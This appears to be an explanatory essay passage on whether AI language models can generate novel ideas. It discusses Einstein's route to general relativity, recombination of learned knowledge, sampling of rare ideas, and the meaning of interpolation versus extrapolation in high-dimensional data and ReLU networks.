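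Zahavy accepts that Einstein had a different motive, the conflict between Newton's theory, in which forces act across empty space, and newer theories in which fields fill space. He thinks an AI system could find this conflict in the literature, much as it finds a bug in code, but that finding it falls far short of knowing how to fix it. He also accepts that a model given Einstein's physical principles could plausibly derive the final equations. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to these equations in 1913 but abandoned them because of a mistaken assumption about static fields. A machine could try dropping each assumption in turn.

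The argument about prediction error fits a system that learns from planetary orbits better than it fits a language model. A model trained on everything physicists had written by 1907 would have learned from their arguments, including complaints about forces acting at a distance, as well as their measurements. Small errors in predicting orbits would not have stopped it from proposing a new theory of gravity, though they would have made it hard to show that the theory was better. Zahavy's account also gives Mercury a larger role than his argument does. Mercury's orbit was among the problems that turned Einstein against his 1913 theory, and explaining it was the first great success of the 1915 version. The anomaly helped him choose between the two versions, though it may have done little to suggest the theory.

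### Could simplicity be the missing signal?

A learner can also prefer theories that explain more with less, for example by choosing the theory with the smallest total when its own length is added to the length of whatever it leaves unexplained. Suppose, with invented figures, that Newton's theory takes 200 bits to write down and its errors about Mercury take another 60. Adding Vulcan takes 40 bits for the planet's mass and orbit but removes the errors, so the total falls from 260 to 240. General relativity also removes the errors, but its unfamiliar geometry brings the total to 400, so the learner chooses Vulcan. If five later observations, such as the bending of starlight, each required another 40-bit repair to Newton's theory, its total would rise to 440 and the learner would choose general relativity.

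Zahavy replies similarly that simplicity often becomes visible only afterwards, and that a system seeking it would have patched Newton's theory. But his reply is only about gravity. By 1907 physicists also had special relativity, in which nothing travels faster than light. This contradicts Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, and adding a planet would not remove the contradiction. A learner that had to describe gravity and light together would have had a reason to replace Newton's theory even if its predictions had been perfect.

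Consistency and simplicity would not have led straight to Einstein's theory. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and described the field with one number at each point. It was simpler than Einstein's theory, which needs ten, but it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. The demand for a unified theory and the small anomaly in Mercury's orbit would together have favoured Einstein, which suggests that there was a signal, though it was weak and scattered.

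Zahavy also points out that Einstein worked through complicated and mistaken equations before he reached simple ones. A search that accepts only immediate improvements would fail in such a case. A search that keeps several unfinished theories could get past the mistaken equations, but it would need a way to decide which theories deserve more work.

### Did Einstein need a body?

Zahavy thinks Einstein's crucial idea came from imagined sensation. Einstein pictured a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall alike. Because this would feel exactly like gravity, Einstein concluded that it was the same phenomenon, which became the equivalence principle. He also said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Zahavy infers that AI needs world models, simulated environments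 in which it can act, such as Google DeepMind's Genie. In his speech, Sutton contradicts this by listing world modelling among the things that cannot produce discovery by themselves.

Newton's mechanics predicts what happens in the lift, so nobody has to feel it. If the lift accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, a ball released 1.2 metres above the floor meets it after about half a second, whether the ball is wood or lead, and the same ball takes the same time on Earth. The new step was to treat the two situations as one. Physics already had a similar idea for steady motion, and Einstein extended it to acceleration. A charge moving at a steady speed has a magnetic field, but an observer moving with the charge finds none. *Book Review* (2008), on a scholarly history of general relativity, explains Einstein's 1907 idea by comparing a gravitational field, which can vanish for an accelerating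 observer, to a magnetic field, which can vanish for a moving one.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe a reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached the equations of general relativity mostly by deduction. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory and treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle. The equations can therefore be derived without imagining a falling body, but this doesn't show that anyone could have derived them this way in 1907, since the quantum theory Feynman used came later and he already knew the result he was trying to reach.

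Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as a second counterexample. In 1900 he proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in separate units, an idea that no bodily sensation suggested to him. They say he was responding to a contradiction, because classical physics implied that a hot object radiates infinite energy. But Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements and then looked for a theory to justify it, so he had the kind of error signal that Zahavy says Einstein lacked. The case still counts against the need for a body. Balani and Panda don't conclude that language models can make the jump. They think that a system's errors must have physical consequences for it before it will give up a rule, and that a model with fixed weights faces none.

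In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) argues more cautiously that embodiment is one way to reach a hypothesis but not the only way. Diagrams and changes of notation can expose a structure that was hard to see before. He reports that a model, given a figure from a paper on gravitational waves, proposed that the mathematics matched a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then checked the match. Farmer presents this as a single case showing that a model can make such a connection, and he proposes a blinded test with decoys to measure how often this happens. Even if the match holds up, the model connected two structures that people had already built.

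*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests a smaller part of the jump. It gives models a task whose stated constraints rule out their usual answer, and several models abandon that answer for a correct one. But the experimenters supply the constraints, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself that gravity and acceleration should obey the same law. The experiments don't show whether a model can do that.

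Zahavy limits his claim about physical simulation to the physical sciences. In mathematics and computer science, he writes, the jump is still necessary, but it may start from abstract material, and its goals may include generality or the fewest possible assumptions. This limit bears on the claim that AI cannot find the next paradigm in AI research, because experiments in that field run on computers and a model can carry them out without a sense of falling. In these fields, Zahavy also accepts something close to the preference for simpler and more general theories that he doubts could have guided a machine to general relativity.

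## The case that recombining learned knowledge is enough for novelty

Chollet, Sutton and Zahavy each think that a model that has learned only from existing text lacks something. Their opponents can accept a form of step 1, that a language model works entirely from what it has learned, and still deny that this prevents it from having new ideas.

### Predicting what inventive people write

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made this case in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had suggested that predicting the next token could at best match human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting text well requires understanding what produced it, including people's thoughts and ways of working. A user could then, he said, ask the network what someone with far greater insight than any real person would do. He expected this to work to a decent degree, though not indefinitely.

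Predicting text that reports a measurement can be harder than writing it. The If Anyone Builds It page *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, gives the example of a medical report that describes a confused, trembling patient and breaks off just before the ammonia result. The doctor only had to write down the result, but a network predicting the next word has to infer it from the symptoms. If the network gives "elevated" a probability of 0.7 and "normal" 0.2, and the next word is "normal", the penalty is −ln 0.2, about 1.6. Over many reports, the network can lower its penalty by learning which symptoms go with which results.

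Derivations reward learning to derive in the same way. Suppose the training text contains many exercises about objects that roll from rest down a slope of height h. The speed v at the bottom satisfies

v² = 2gh / (1 + c),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c depends on how the object's mass is spread out. For a hoop c is 1, for a solid cylinder 1/2 and for a solid ball 2/5, so the exercises end in gh, (4/3)gh and (10/7)gh. A network can memorize these three endings. If it then meets an exercise about a thin hollow ball, for which c is 2/3, it may give the correct ending a probability of only 0.001, for a penalty of about 6.9. A network that had learned the last steps of the working might give (6/5)gh a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of about 0.1. As with addition, learning the method eventually lowers the average penalty more than memorizing further answers.

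Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, uses such cases to argue that a model's ability is not limited to that of the people who wrote its training text. His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Anyone can write such a line by multiplying 7,919 by 6,841, but a network that reads 54,173,879 first has to factorize it to predict the primes. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, likewise argues that a model is not limited to the ability of the smartest author in its training data.

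Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models will not learn to factorize large numbers this way. His argument therefore shows that training keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but not that training produces it. Some readers raised a similar objection in the comments on his post. One complained that the title describes what the models are, while the argument covers only the task they train on.

When Patel asked where the network would get the insight of Sutskever's imagined genius, Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of ordinary people. But going from ordinary people to someone abler than all of them is extrapolation, so this part of the argument contradicts step 1. A more modest request would be for the work of someone with a specialist's knowledge of both knot theory and protein chemistry. Few such people exist, but the training text covers both subjects.

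Scientific papers also leave out much of the process that produced them, including failed attempts. They usually state the main idea in the title or abstract, so a network trained on a paper in order gets the idea before the argument for it. Predicting the rest of the paper rewards justifying the idea, and only the few tokens that state it reward thinking of it. Sutskever has since become more cautious about current models, and in November 2025 he told Patel that inadequate generalization could help explain why they do better on tests than in real use.

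### Billions of untried pairs

Even a model that could only combine known techniques would have many combinations to try. Suppose there are 100,000 known techniques. They form about 5 billion pairs and about 170 trillion triples. Someone who spent an hour on each pair would need 2.5 million working years. If one pair in a million were useful, there would be 5,000 useful pairs.

Much human invention is recombination. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) cites earlier research finding that half of US patents in the nineteenth century combined existing technologies in a new way, and that more than three quarters have done so recently. Few patents change a field, so this is better evidence that recombination produces new results than that it produces new paradigms.

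The difficulty is choosing among the combinations. Jones repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof, at an early seminar, agreed that the number of combinations was huge but asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. Jones also proves that, in general, if the quality of each attempt is random and independent, the chance that the next attempt after K attempts beats the best so far is about 1/K. If quality follows an exponential distribution, which is a common one, the best result grows with the logarithm of K, so going from a thousand attempts to a million only doubles it. Real ideas are not independent, and someone who understands why one combination failed can skip others like it. A system that recombined ideas without that understanding would soon need a very large number of attempts to find each improvement.

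In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes a way to choose among combinations. A program picks two stored concepts at random and asks a model for a connection that isn't obvious. A critic model then scores the answer for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and the program adds the best answers to the store. The program can later combine a saved pair with a third concept, so it can reach a combination of three concepts if at least one of the pairs within it seemed worth saving. Gwern expects almost all the combinations to be useless and guesses that the process could cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use.

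Adding successful combinations to the store also makes recombining old concepts less distinct from forming new ones. Negative numbers, which can be built from pairs of counting numbers, show that a new concept can be a combination of old ones. It is less clear whether repeated recombination leads to fundamentally new ideas in practice. Teng, an economist at Yale, says a central question for economic growth is whether recombination keeps progress going or slows it by crowding out fundamentally new ideas.

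### What human inventors do differently

Human inventors also work from what they have learned. The programmer Sean Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, writes that he cannot have an idea wholly separate from what he has read or experienced, and that people are "bounded by their training data" too. If that limit ruled out new ideas from models, it would also rule them out from people. Anyone who thinks only people can have new ideas therefore needs to name a difference between people and models and say how to test it.

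Language models and human inventors may both learn by prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the training of language models with predictive coding, a theory in which the brain predicts its sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. If the theory is right, learning by prediction can produce an inventor, though it doesn't follow that a network trained on text will become one.

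In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) remarks that a lot of perfectly good human mathematics consists of putting together existing knowledge and methods. He gave the model a question by Mel Nathanson about sets of k whole numbers whose pairwise sums take a prescribed number of different values. Nathanson had shown that such sets can be built from numbers up to 2^k − 1, or about a million for k = 20. In 17 minutes the model found a construction whose largest number grows only in proportion to k².

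Gowers thinks Nathanson's argument uses powers of two because their pairwise sums are all different. The model replaced them with a more compact set that has the same property. For example, the pairwise sums of 0, 1, 4 and 6 are all different, while the first four powers of two go up to 8. Such compact sets were already well known, so the new result combined a known set with a known argument. Gowers adds that the substitution becomes obvious only after someone has restated Nathanson's argument in these terms, and he can't tell whether the model did this.

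The model then improved a harder result by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, about sums of more than two numbers. Rajagopal called its main idea "completely original" as far as he could tell, and said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. The idea used sets whose constructions date from 1938 and 1963, and the rest of the proof closely followed his own. The idea was therefore both original and a recombination, which suggests that the two aren't opposites. However, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's training involved more than text prediction, so the case doesn't show what imitation alone can do. Gowers also wrote that in his other collaborations, models had made useful contributions but had not yet supplied game-changing ideas.

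Gwern points out that people keep learning from their own thoughts, while a model's weights stay fixed during use, and knows of no major discovery by anyone who could not form new memories. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by letting one copy of a model update its weights over months of work on a problem and comparing it with a copy that starts afresh each day. Gowers doubts whether models can tell interesting observations from dull ones in fields where nobody has set a question. To test this, mathematicians and models could each choose from the same list of observations, and researchers could later check whose choices had proved more fruitful.

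Goedecke tried to build something like Gwern's loop and found that simply asking models such as o3 and GPT-4.1 to connect two random ideas worked poorly. Those models date from 2025. He also does not report giving the same pairs to people, who might have done no better.

### Low training loss and unseen text

Another argument for a barrier is that training reduces the training loss, an average penalty, by making existing text more probable, so the model can only repeat what it has seen. This is true of one imaginary case, a network of unlimited capacity trained until the loss could go no lower. It would reproduce the training documents in their observed proportions and give every other text a probability of zero.

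A network can come very close to that minimum and still produce new text. Suppose it has memorized every document but keeps 1% of its probability for text outside the collection. Each training document becomes 0.99 times as probable as before, which raises its penalty by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.00001 per token. The network would also do far better on new text than the perfect memorizer, whose penalty there would be infinite.

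Statisticians can estimate how much probability a model should keep for unseen text. This missing mass is the chance that a new example from the source is absent from the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the standard estimate, the share of training examples that appear exactly once. If 200 out of 1,000 statements appear once, the missing mass is about 20%. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model produces false statements at roughly this rate. A model is calibrated if the statements it gives the same probability occur that often on average.

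*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) defines innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. The paper shows that a calibrated model must have some innovation if the missing mass, the true probability of those unseen statements, is large enough. Good prediction then requires new output. The paper also proves that innovation almost always brings false statements, and that more training data alone cannot remove them. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption suits arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but not facts that a model could work out, such as the speed of a hollow ball.

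The mathematics does not determine how good the new statements are. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated procedure that repeats memorized facts and, at the right rate, adds unseen statements chosen at random. Almost all of these new statements would be false.

### Why good ideas are unlikely samples

A stronger objection is that sampling favours the typical continuation, while a good new idea is by definition rare. Suppose a model gives the standard answer a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among 1,000 unusual answers, one of which is a valuable idea. The idea then appears about once in 10,000 samples. Developers can raise the temperature, a setting that makes probabilities more equal before sampling. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. The idea now appears about once in 1,100 samples, but 91% of all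 answers are unusual, and still only one in 1,000 of those is the valuable idea.

Training models to predict one token at a time may make this worse. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Its inventor must think of the last word before writing "shoes" and "spies". They built simple tasks with the same structure, such as naming two children and then the parent they share, and measured what share of a model's answers were valid, different from one another and absent from its training data. Models trained to predict the next token did worse than models trained on several tokens at once, and copied more of their training examples.

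The next-token models found some new answers, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe the gap as inefficient use of data, not as an impossibility. All the answers came from the same distribution as the training examples, and they admit that this is a far simpler kind of novelty than real tasks require. They also found that a model trained with a random string in front of each example gave varied and original answers even when it always chose the most probable token.

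An unusual conclusion can also follow from ordinary steps. If an argument has 30 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, it completes the argument about once in 24 attempts, even if nobody has reached the conclusion before. The objection is stronger for an idea that depends on one improbable step. If the model takes that step once in 10,000 attempts on average, it needs about 7,000 attempts for a 50% chance of producing the idea at least once. Someone must then recognize the idea among thousands of others, which takes little effort only where a checker can test them.

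## What interpolation means in high dimensions

Recombination can produce new results, so the force of step 1 depends on what "only interpolates" rules out. The most exact version of the phrase uses the convex hull. Each training example becomes a list of d numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space of d dimensions. For N training points x_1, …, x_N, the hull consists of every point of the form

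α_1 x_1 + α_2 x_2 + … + α_N x_N,

where no weight α_i is negative and the weights add up to 1. Hull interpolation means predicting at a point in this set, and hull extrapolation means predicting at any other point.

If the training points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (1, 1) is in their convex hull, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The point (3, 3) is outside the hull, even though both its coordinates are within the training range of 0 to 4. The coordinates of each training point add up to at most 4, so those of any weighted average do too, but 3 + 3 = 6.

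Deep learning theorists also use "interpolation" in an unrelated sense. A network interpolates its training data if it reproduces every training answer exactly, including the wrong ones. Deep networks often do this and still predict well on new data, although textbooks warned that fitting noisy data exactly would ruin such predictions. *Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) discusses why this can work. A simple method that does the same averages the answers of nearby training points, giving each a weight that grows without limit as the new point approaches it. The method returns the wrong label for a mislabelled training photograph, but a little further away the correctly labelled neighbours outweigh it. This sense concerns what a network does at its training points, whereas step 1 concerns what it does elsewhere. Language models don't normally interpolate in this sense, because the same opening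 words continue differently in different documents and no model can be certain of every next token.

### Why new points fall outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never lies in the convex hull of the training set. A short calculation gives some idea why. Suppose N training points and one new point come from the same source, and their coordinates are independent and vary continuously. On the first coordinate, the new value is equally likely to take any place in the order of all N + 1 values. It is the smallest with probability 1/(N + 1) and the largest with the same probability, so it falls between the others with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1). The chance that this happens on all d coordinates is

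((N − 1)/(N + 1))^d.

An average always lies between the smallest and largest values, so a point that falls outside the training range on even one coordinate is outside the hull. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the chance of being inside. With 1,000 training points, the bound is 0.82 for 100 dimensions, 0.14 for 1,000 dimensions and about 2 in a billion for 10,000.

The true chance is much lower than the cap, because many points pass the range test and still lie outside the hull, as (3, 3) did. A thousand points span at most 999 dimensions, so in a space of 1,000 dimensions their hull has no volume, just as a flat sheet has no volume in three dimensions. The true chance is therefore zero, although the cap is 0.14. The cap is also of little use for large data sets. With a million training points and 3,072 dimensions, it is 0.99.

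Balestriero and colleagues therefore rely on a theorem, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988), about points spread evenly through a ball. In their statement of it, as d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull goes to 1 if N is above

2^(d/2) / d

and to 0 if N is below it. For 100 dimensions the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 11 trillion points. That is a large number but not an impossible one, given that a typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens.

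That threshold concerns whether any of the N points lies in the hull of the others, rather than whether a new point does. Only about 0.6% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume lies within 95% of its radius, so a random point is almost always close to the surface, where other points seldom surround it. But among trillions of points, the innermost is about three quarters of the way from the center to the surface, which is roughly where the others begin to enclose it. Enclosing a typical new point, which is closer to the surface, takes far more data.

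The chance that a typical point lies in the hull equals the average share of the ball that the hull fills. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, report that this share goes from 0 to 1 around N = d^(d/2), which is 10^100 points in 100 dimensions. A finer formula that they quote puts the halfway mark nearer 10^93. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) likewise finds that the number of points must grow faster than exponentially with dimension for a family of distributions on the ball. A solid cube takes fewer points to fill, but its threshold of about 2.14^d is still about 10^33 points in 100 dimensions. These corrected thresholds strengthen the conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues, since no data set could approach them.

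### Images and learned features

Real data are not spread evenly through a ball, and Balestriero and colleagues tested whether the structure of data makes interpolation easier. They first placed artificial data along a bent curve, which is a one-dimensional manifold. The number of points needed to enclose a new one still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions through which the curve bent. When they confined the data to a four-dimensional flat slice, the number stayed the same however many dimensions surrounded the slice. The number of points needed therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

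New points on a curved manifold can fall outside the convex hull of the training points. On a circle, for example, the straight line between two points runs inside the circle, so no point on the circle is an average of other points on it. Even with a billion training points on the circle, every new one would lie outside their hull.

They then used three standard sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR) and larger photographs (ImageNet). They cut a patch from the centre of each image, or shrank the whole image, and counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images. The share inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of pixel values increased, and was negligible long before they reached the full image.

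They repeated the test on the features that a network computes, since a network doesn't compare raw pixels. ResNet18, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, turns each image into 512 numbers. With ten of these numbers, picked at random, at least 90% of the test images in each set lay in the hull. With 30, the share was 14% for the digits, 1% for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR. Adding the other 482 numbers could not raise these shares, since a point that lies outside the hull on some coordinates also lies outside it on all of them together. Current language models use vectors of thousands of numbers, so new text is even less likely to lie in the hull, unless the vectors stay close to a flat, low-dimensional slice of the space.

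In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) measured how far the CIFAR-10 test images are from the convex hull of the training set, which has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each. For each test image, he computed the nearest point in the hull. Every test image lay outside the hull. The farthest was about 3,500 units away, which is less than the average distance between two training images (4,838 units) and far less than the largest (13,621 units).

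The distances were small because the images have something in common. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values of all the images, the test images were orders of magnitude farther outside the hull. He concludes that classifying ordinary test images means extrapolating "to some moderate degree", and distinguishes this from going beyond the scope of the training set, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in a scan. The test images also stayed outside the hull in the last 64 features of a trained network.

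If step 1 refers to hull interpolation, it is false even for a program that reads handwritten digits, because nearly every test image lies outside the hull. Going outside the hull is therefore not evidence of inventiveness. So LeCun can consistently claim both that networks always extrapolate in this sense and that language models only retrieve.

We still need to explain why networks succeed outside the hull, because the training data don't determine what they do there. Yousefzadeh trained small networks to separate two groups of points in a plane. Three networks with 30 units each, trained in different ways, all separated the groups perfectly, but their boundaries differed outside the hull.

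### Sentences and double exposures

The hull test fails completely for text in its simplest numerical form, one-hot coding, which represents each word as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for that word. With a vocabulary of "cats", "dogs", "chase" and "fear", "cats" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1, 0, 0). A three-word sentence is a list of twelve numbers, three of which are 1.

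The sentence "cats chase dogs" cannot be a weighted average of other sentences. Its first four numbers are 1, 0, 0, 0, so every sentence with a positive weight would have to begin with "cats", since any other first word would put a positive number where there should be a 0. For the same reason, the second word would have to be "chase" and the third "dogs", which leaves only "cats chase dogs" itself. Geometrically, every sentence is a corner of a many-sided solid called a polytope, and a corner is never an average of other points in the solid.

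Under this coding, a model confined to the hull could only repeat its training sentences word for word. Kimuya and colleagues' claim that language models cannot reliably leave the hull would then be false for almost any long sentence a model writes. The claim might be true for the vectors inside a model, but that would depend on which layer was measured and how many dimensions its vectors actually use.

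The hull test includes pictures that resemble nothing in the training set, even though it excludes an ordinary new photograph of a cat. The average of two photographs, like the smudge made from a 3 and an 8, lies in the hull but looks like a double exposure. The average of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images is also in the hull, and it is a blur.

### Distance to the nearest examples

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the conclusion that networks extrapolate and argues that the hull should be measured in the coordinates that really describe the data. For example, a single angle describes each point on a circle. If training points lie at 20° and 40°, a new point at 30° is between them by angle but outside their hull in the plane.

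To look for such coordinates, he trained networks to classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and examined the last hidden layer, which had 128 units. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress the 128 numbers into a narrow layer and reconstruct them from it. Eight numbers in the narrow layer, and sometimes only four, were enough to keep the original network's accuracy when he fed the reconstructed numbers back into it. With two to eight numbers in the narrow layer, nearly all the test images lay in the hull of the training images there, but with sixteen, about half did.

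Part of this result comes from reducing the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, tens of thousands of training points would enclose almost any new point from the same distribution. Balestriero and colleagues had shown how such a reduction can mislead. They took the corners of an eight-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight common methods. The resulting plots wrongly suggested interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers this concern, since it shows that the narrow layer kept the information the classifier needed. But a network that sorts images into ten classes has to keep little more than the differences between those classes, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and so probably needs many more dimensions.

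He also used the sixteen-dimensional layer to test whether being in the hull or distance to the nearest training image better predicted if the network would classify a test image correctly. Distance was the better predictor. The network made more errors on images far from any training image, even inside the hull, and was likely to classify images close to one correctly, even outside it. Better networks had a larger difference in distance between the images they classified correctly and those they got wrong. The main exception was a simple network that did poorly on the photographs.

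Bonnasse-Gahot takes this as evidence for Chollet's account, in which accuracy declines with distance from the examples. Interpolation does predict this decline, but some of it may reflect how ambiguous the images are, because a badly written 7 is both far from other 7s and hard for a person to read. He contrasts the networks with people, who generalize further, but his experiments did not include people.

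### Can anyone measure manifold interpolation?

Chollet can accept everything Balestriero and colleagues found about the hull, because his claim in *Deep Learning with Python* is about manifold interpolation, along the curved surface where the data lie. But his definition replaces an exact test with one that requires knowing the surface, and nobody can specify the surface on which all handwritten digits lie, let alone all English text. Researchers have to estimate it, usually from the features of a trained network. The estimate may then favour the theory, because a network that misclassifies a 7 as a 1 will often have placed it among the 1s.

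Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring distance before they know whether the network was right. Bonnasse-Gahot's main measure, the distance to the nearest training image, allows this. He also tried the distance to the nearest training image of the correct class, which requires knowing the correct answer and so comes closer to measuring success.

One could measure betweenness along paths on the surface. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) studies models that turn a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image or other output. The length of a path between two examples' codes is the sum of the small changes in the output along it. The paper shows that, by this measure, a straight line between two codes can be far longer than the shortest path, so the line's midpoint may be a poor guide to what lies between the examples.

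Suppose A and B are training examples and C is a new one. To test whether C lies between A and B, a researcher could add the lengths of the shortest paths from A to C and from C to B, then subtract the length of the shortest path from A to B. If the result is zero, C lies between them. On the circle, with A at 20° and B at 40°, a point at 30° gives 10 + 10 − 20 = 0, while a point at 70° gives 50 + 30 − 20 = 60. The calculation does not depend on whether a network gives the right answer at C, but it does require a generative model that has learned the surface correctly, which a researcher would have to check separately. The test is also harder to apply to text, because no sentence lies halfway between "cats chase dogs" and "dogs fear cats", even though the vectors inside a model have a midpoint.

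A new case can differ from every training example in a variable that never changes in the training data, and distance describes this kind of difference poorly. Someone who has boiled water only at sea level has no data on how air pressure affects boiling, so their data don't show what will happen on a mountain. Similarly, suppose every training example has y = 0 and the answer is always x². The rules x², x² + y² and x² + 100y all fit perfectly, but at x = 3 and y = 2 they give 9, 13 and 209.

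*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "hyperpolation" for prediction outside the flat space that contains all the data, and "extrapolation" for prediction outside the data's convex hull but within that space. The paper raises the question of whether a few examples just off that space would help much. Zeng and colleagues' experiment with zero hints that they might, since a network first trained on text needed few example sums involving zero. The comparison is loose, though, because zero is another number rather than a new dimension.

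### Probability density

A definition by probability avoids geometry. It asks how likely the training distribution is to produce an example of this kind, or, for continuous data, how high its probability density is there. This is close to the usual meaning of "out of distribution". *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) warns against treating every example outside the hull as out of distribution, and the CIFAR-10 test images show why, since they are the same kind of photograph as the training images and all lie outside. The definitions disagree on several simple cases:

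| Example | Convex hull | Manifold | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new photograph of a cat | Outside | Between known examples, if they are dense enough | Likely |
| A double exposure of two training photographs | Inside | Off the surface | Unlikely |
| A new but ordinary sentence | Outside | Depends on how the model represents sentences | Likely |
| A thirty-digit sum, after training on four-digit sums | Outside | Depends on how the model represents numbers | Unlikely |

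Probability gives the most sensible answers here, but only when applied to kinds of examples rather than single ones. Suppose you toss a biased coin 100 times, and it lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a chance of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable. Yet a typical result has around 90 heads, because there are trillions of such sequences and only one with no tails. Similarly, a page that repeats one common phrase could be more probable than any ordinary page and still be very unusual. A useful test therefore has to check whether an example's probability is close to that of ordinary samples from the source.

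A language model's penalty on a text comes from the probability it assigns to that text. Using this penalty to measure distance would be circular for step 1, because it is high exactly where the model predicted badly. A second model trained on the same text would give a more independent estimate, though it might have the same weaknesses.

Researchers can also search the training text for similar passages, if the developer makes that text available, but they have to decide what counts as similar. Matching strings of words would treat Chollet's altered puzzle about steel and feathers as almost identical to the familiar one, and a paraphrase of the familiar one as new.

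Researchers who generate their own training data don't face this difficulty, because they can decide which inputs are out of distribution before they test the network.

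## Whether networks apply learned rules outside their training range

Researchers can prove how one simple kind of network, the feedforward network, behaves outside its training range. It passes its input through layers of units, most commonly ReLUs. Each ReLU computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). Its output is flat on one side of some point and a straight slope on the other. The network adds up many of these bent lines, so it can follow a curve only by placing bends along it.

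Four units are enough to approximate x² between −1 and 1:

f(x) = ½ max(0, x) + max(0, x − ½) + ½ max(0, −x) + max(0, −x − ½).

This function equals x² at −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, and between those points it is never off by more than 1/16. On the right, its last bend is at x = ½, so it keeps a slope of 1.5 from there on and gives 2.5 at x = 2. A network with more units can place its bends closer together, and its slope at the edge of the data approaches the slope of the curve itself, which is 2 at x = 1. If it continues along that tangent, it predicts

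1 + 2(x − 1) = 2x − 1,

which is 3 at x = 2, where the true value is 4, and 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

The shape of a ReLU network's units guarantees only that the network eventually becomes straight, so it could still bend at x = 5. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the usual training method makes it straight soon after the data end. Along any direction from the origin, the network's slope approaches a fixed value, and the remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the distance. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks trained in tiny steps, but networks of other depths and widths behaved the same way in experiments. The final slope depends on the training data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it matches the tangent's.

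### When extrapolation succeeds

A network that continues in a straight line outside its training range will be right if the true relation is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks learn linear relations everywhere, given enough examples that cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input never varied in training, or when some inputs were always negative. They compare this to photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

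A designer can help a network extrapolate by building the nonlinear part of a problem into its input. If a network learning x² receives x² as its input instead of x, it only has to learn that the output equals the input, so it can be right outside its training range, at x = 10 for example. Changing the network's units can also work. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated x² well, but four-layer ones did not, because stacked squares produce higher powers such as x⁴.

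Xu and colleagues applied the first idea to gravity. They trained a network to predict the velocities of several bodies that attract one another. When it received only the bodies' masses, positions and velocities, it did poorly on unfamiliar masses and distances. It did much better when it also received, for each pair, one body's mass times the displacement between them, divided by the cube of the distance. That quantity adds no information, but it is Newton's law of gravity without the constant, so the researchers had already given the network the hard part of the rule.

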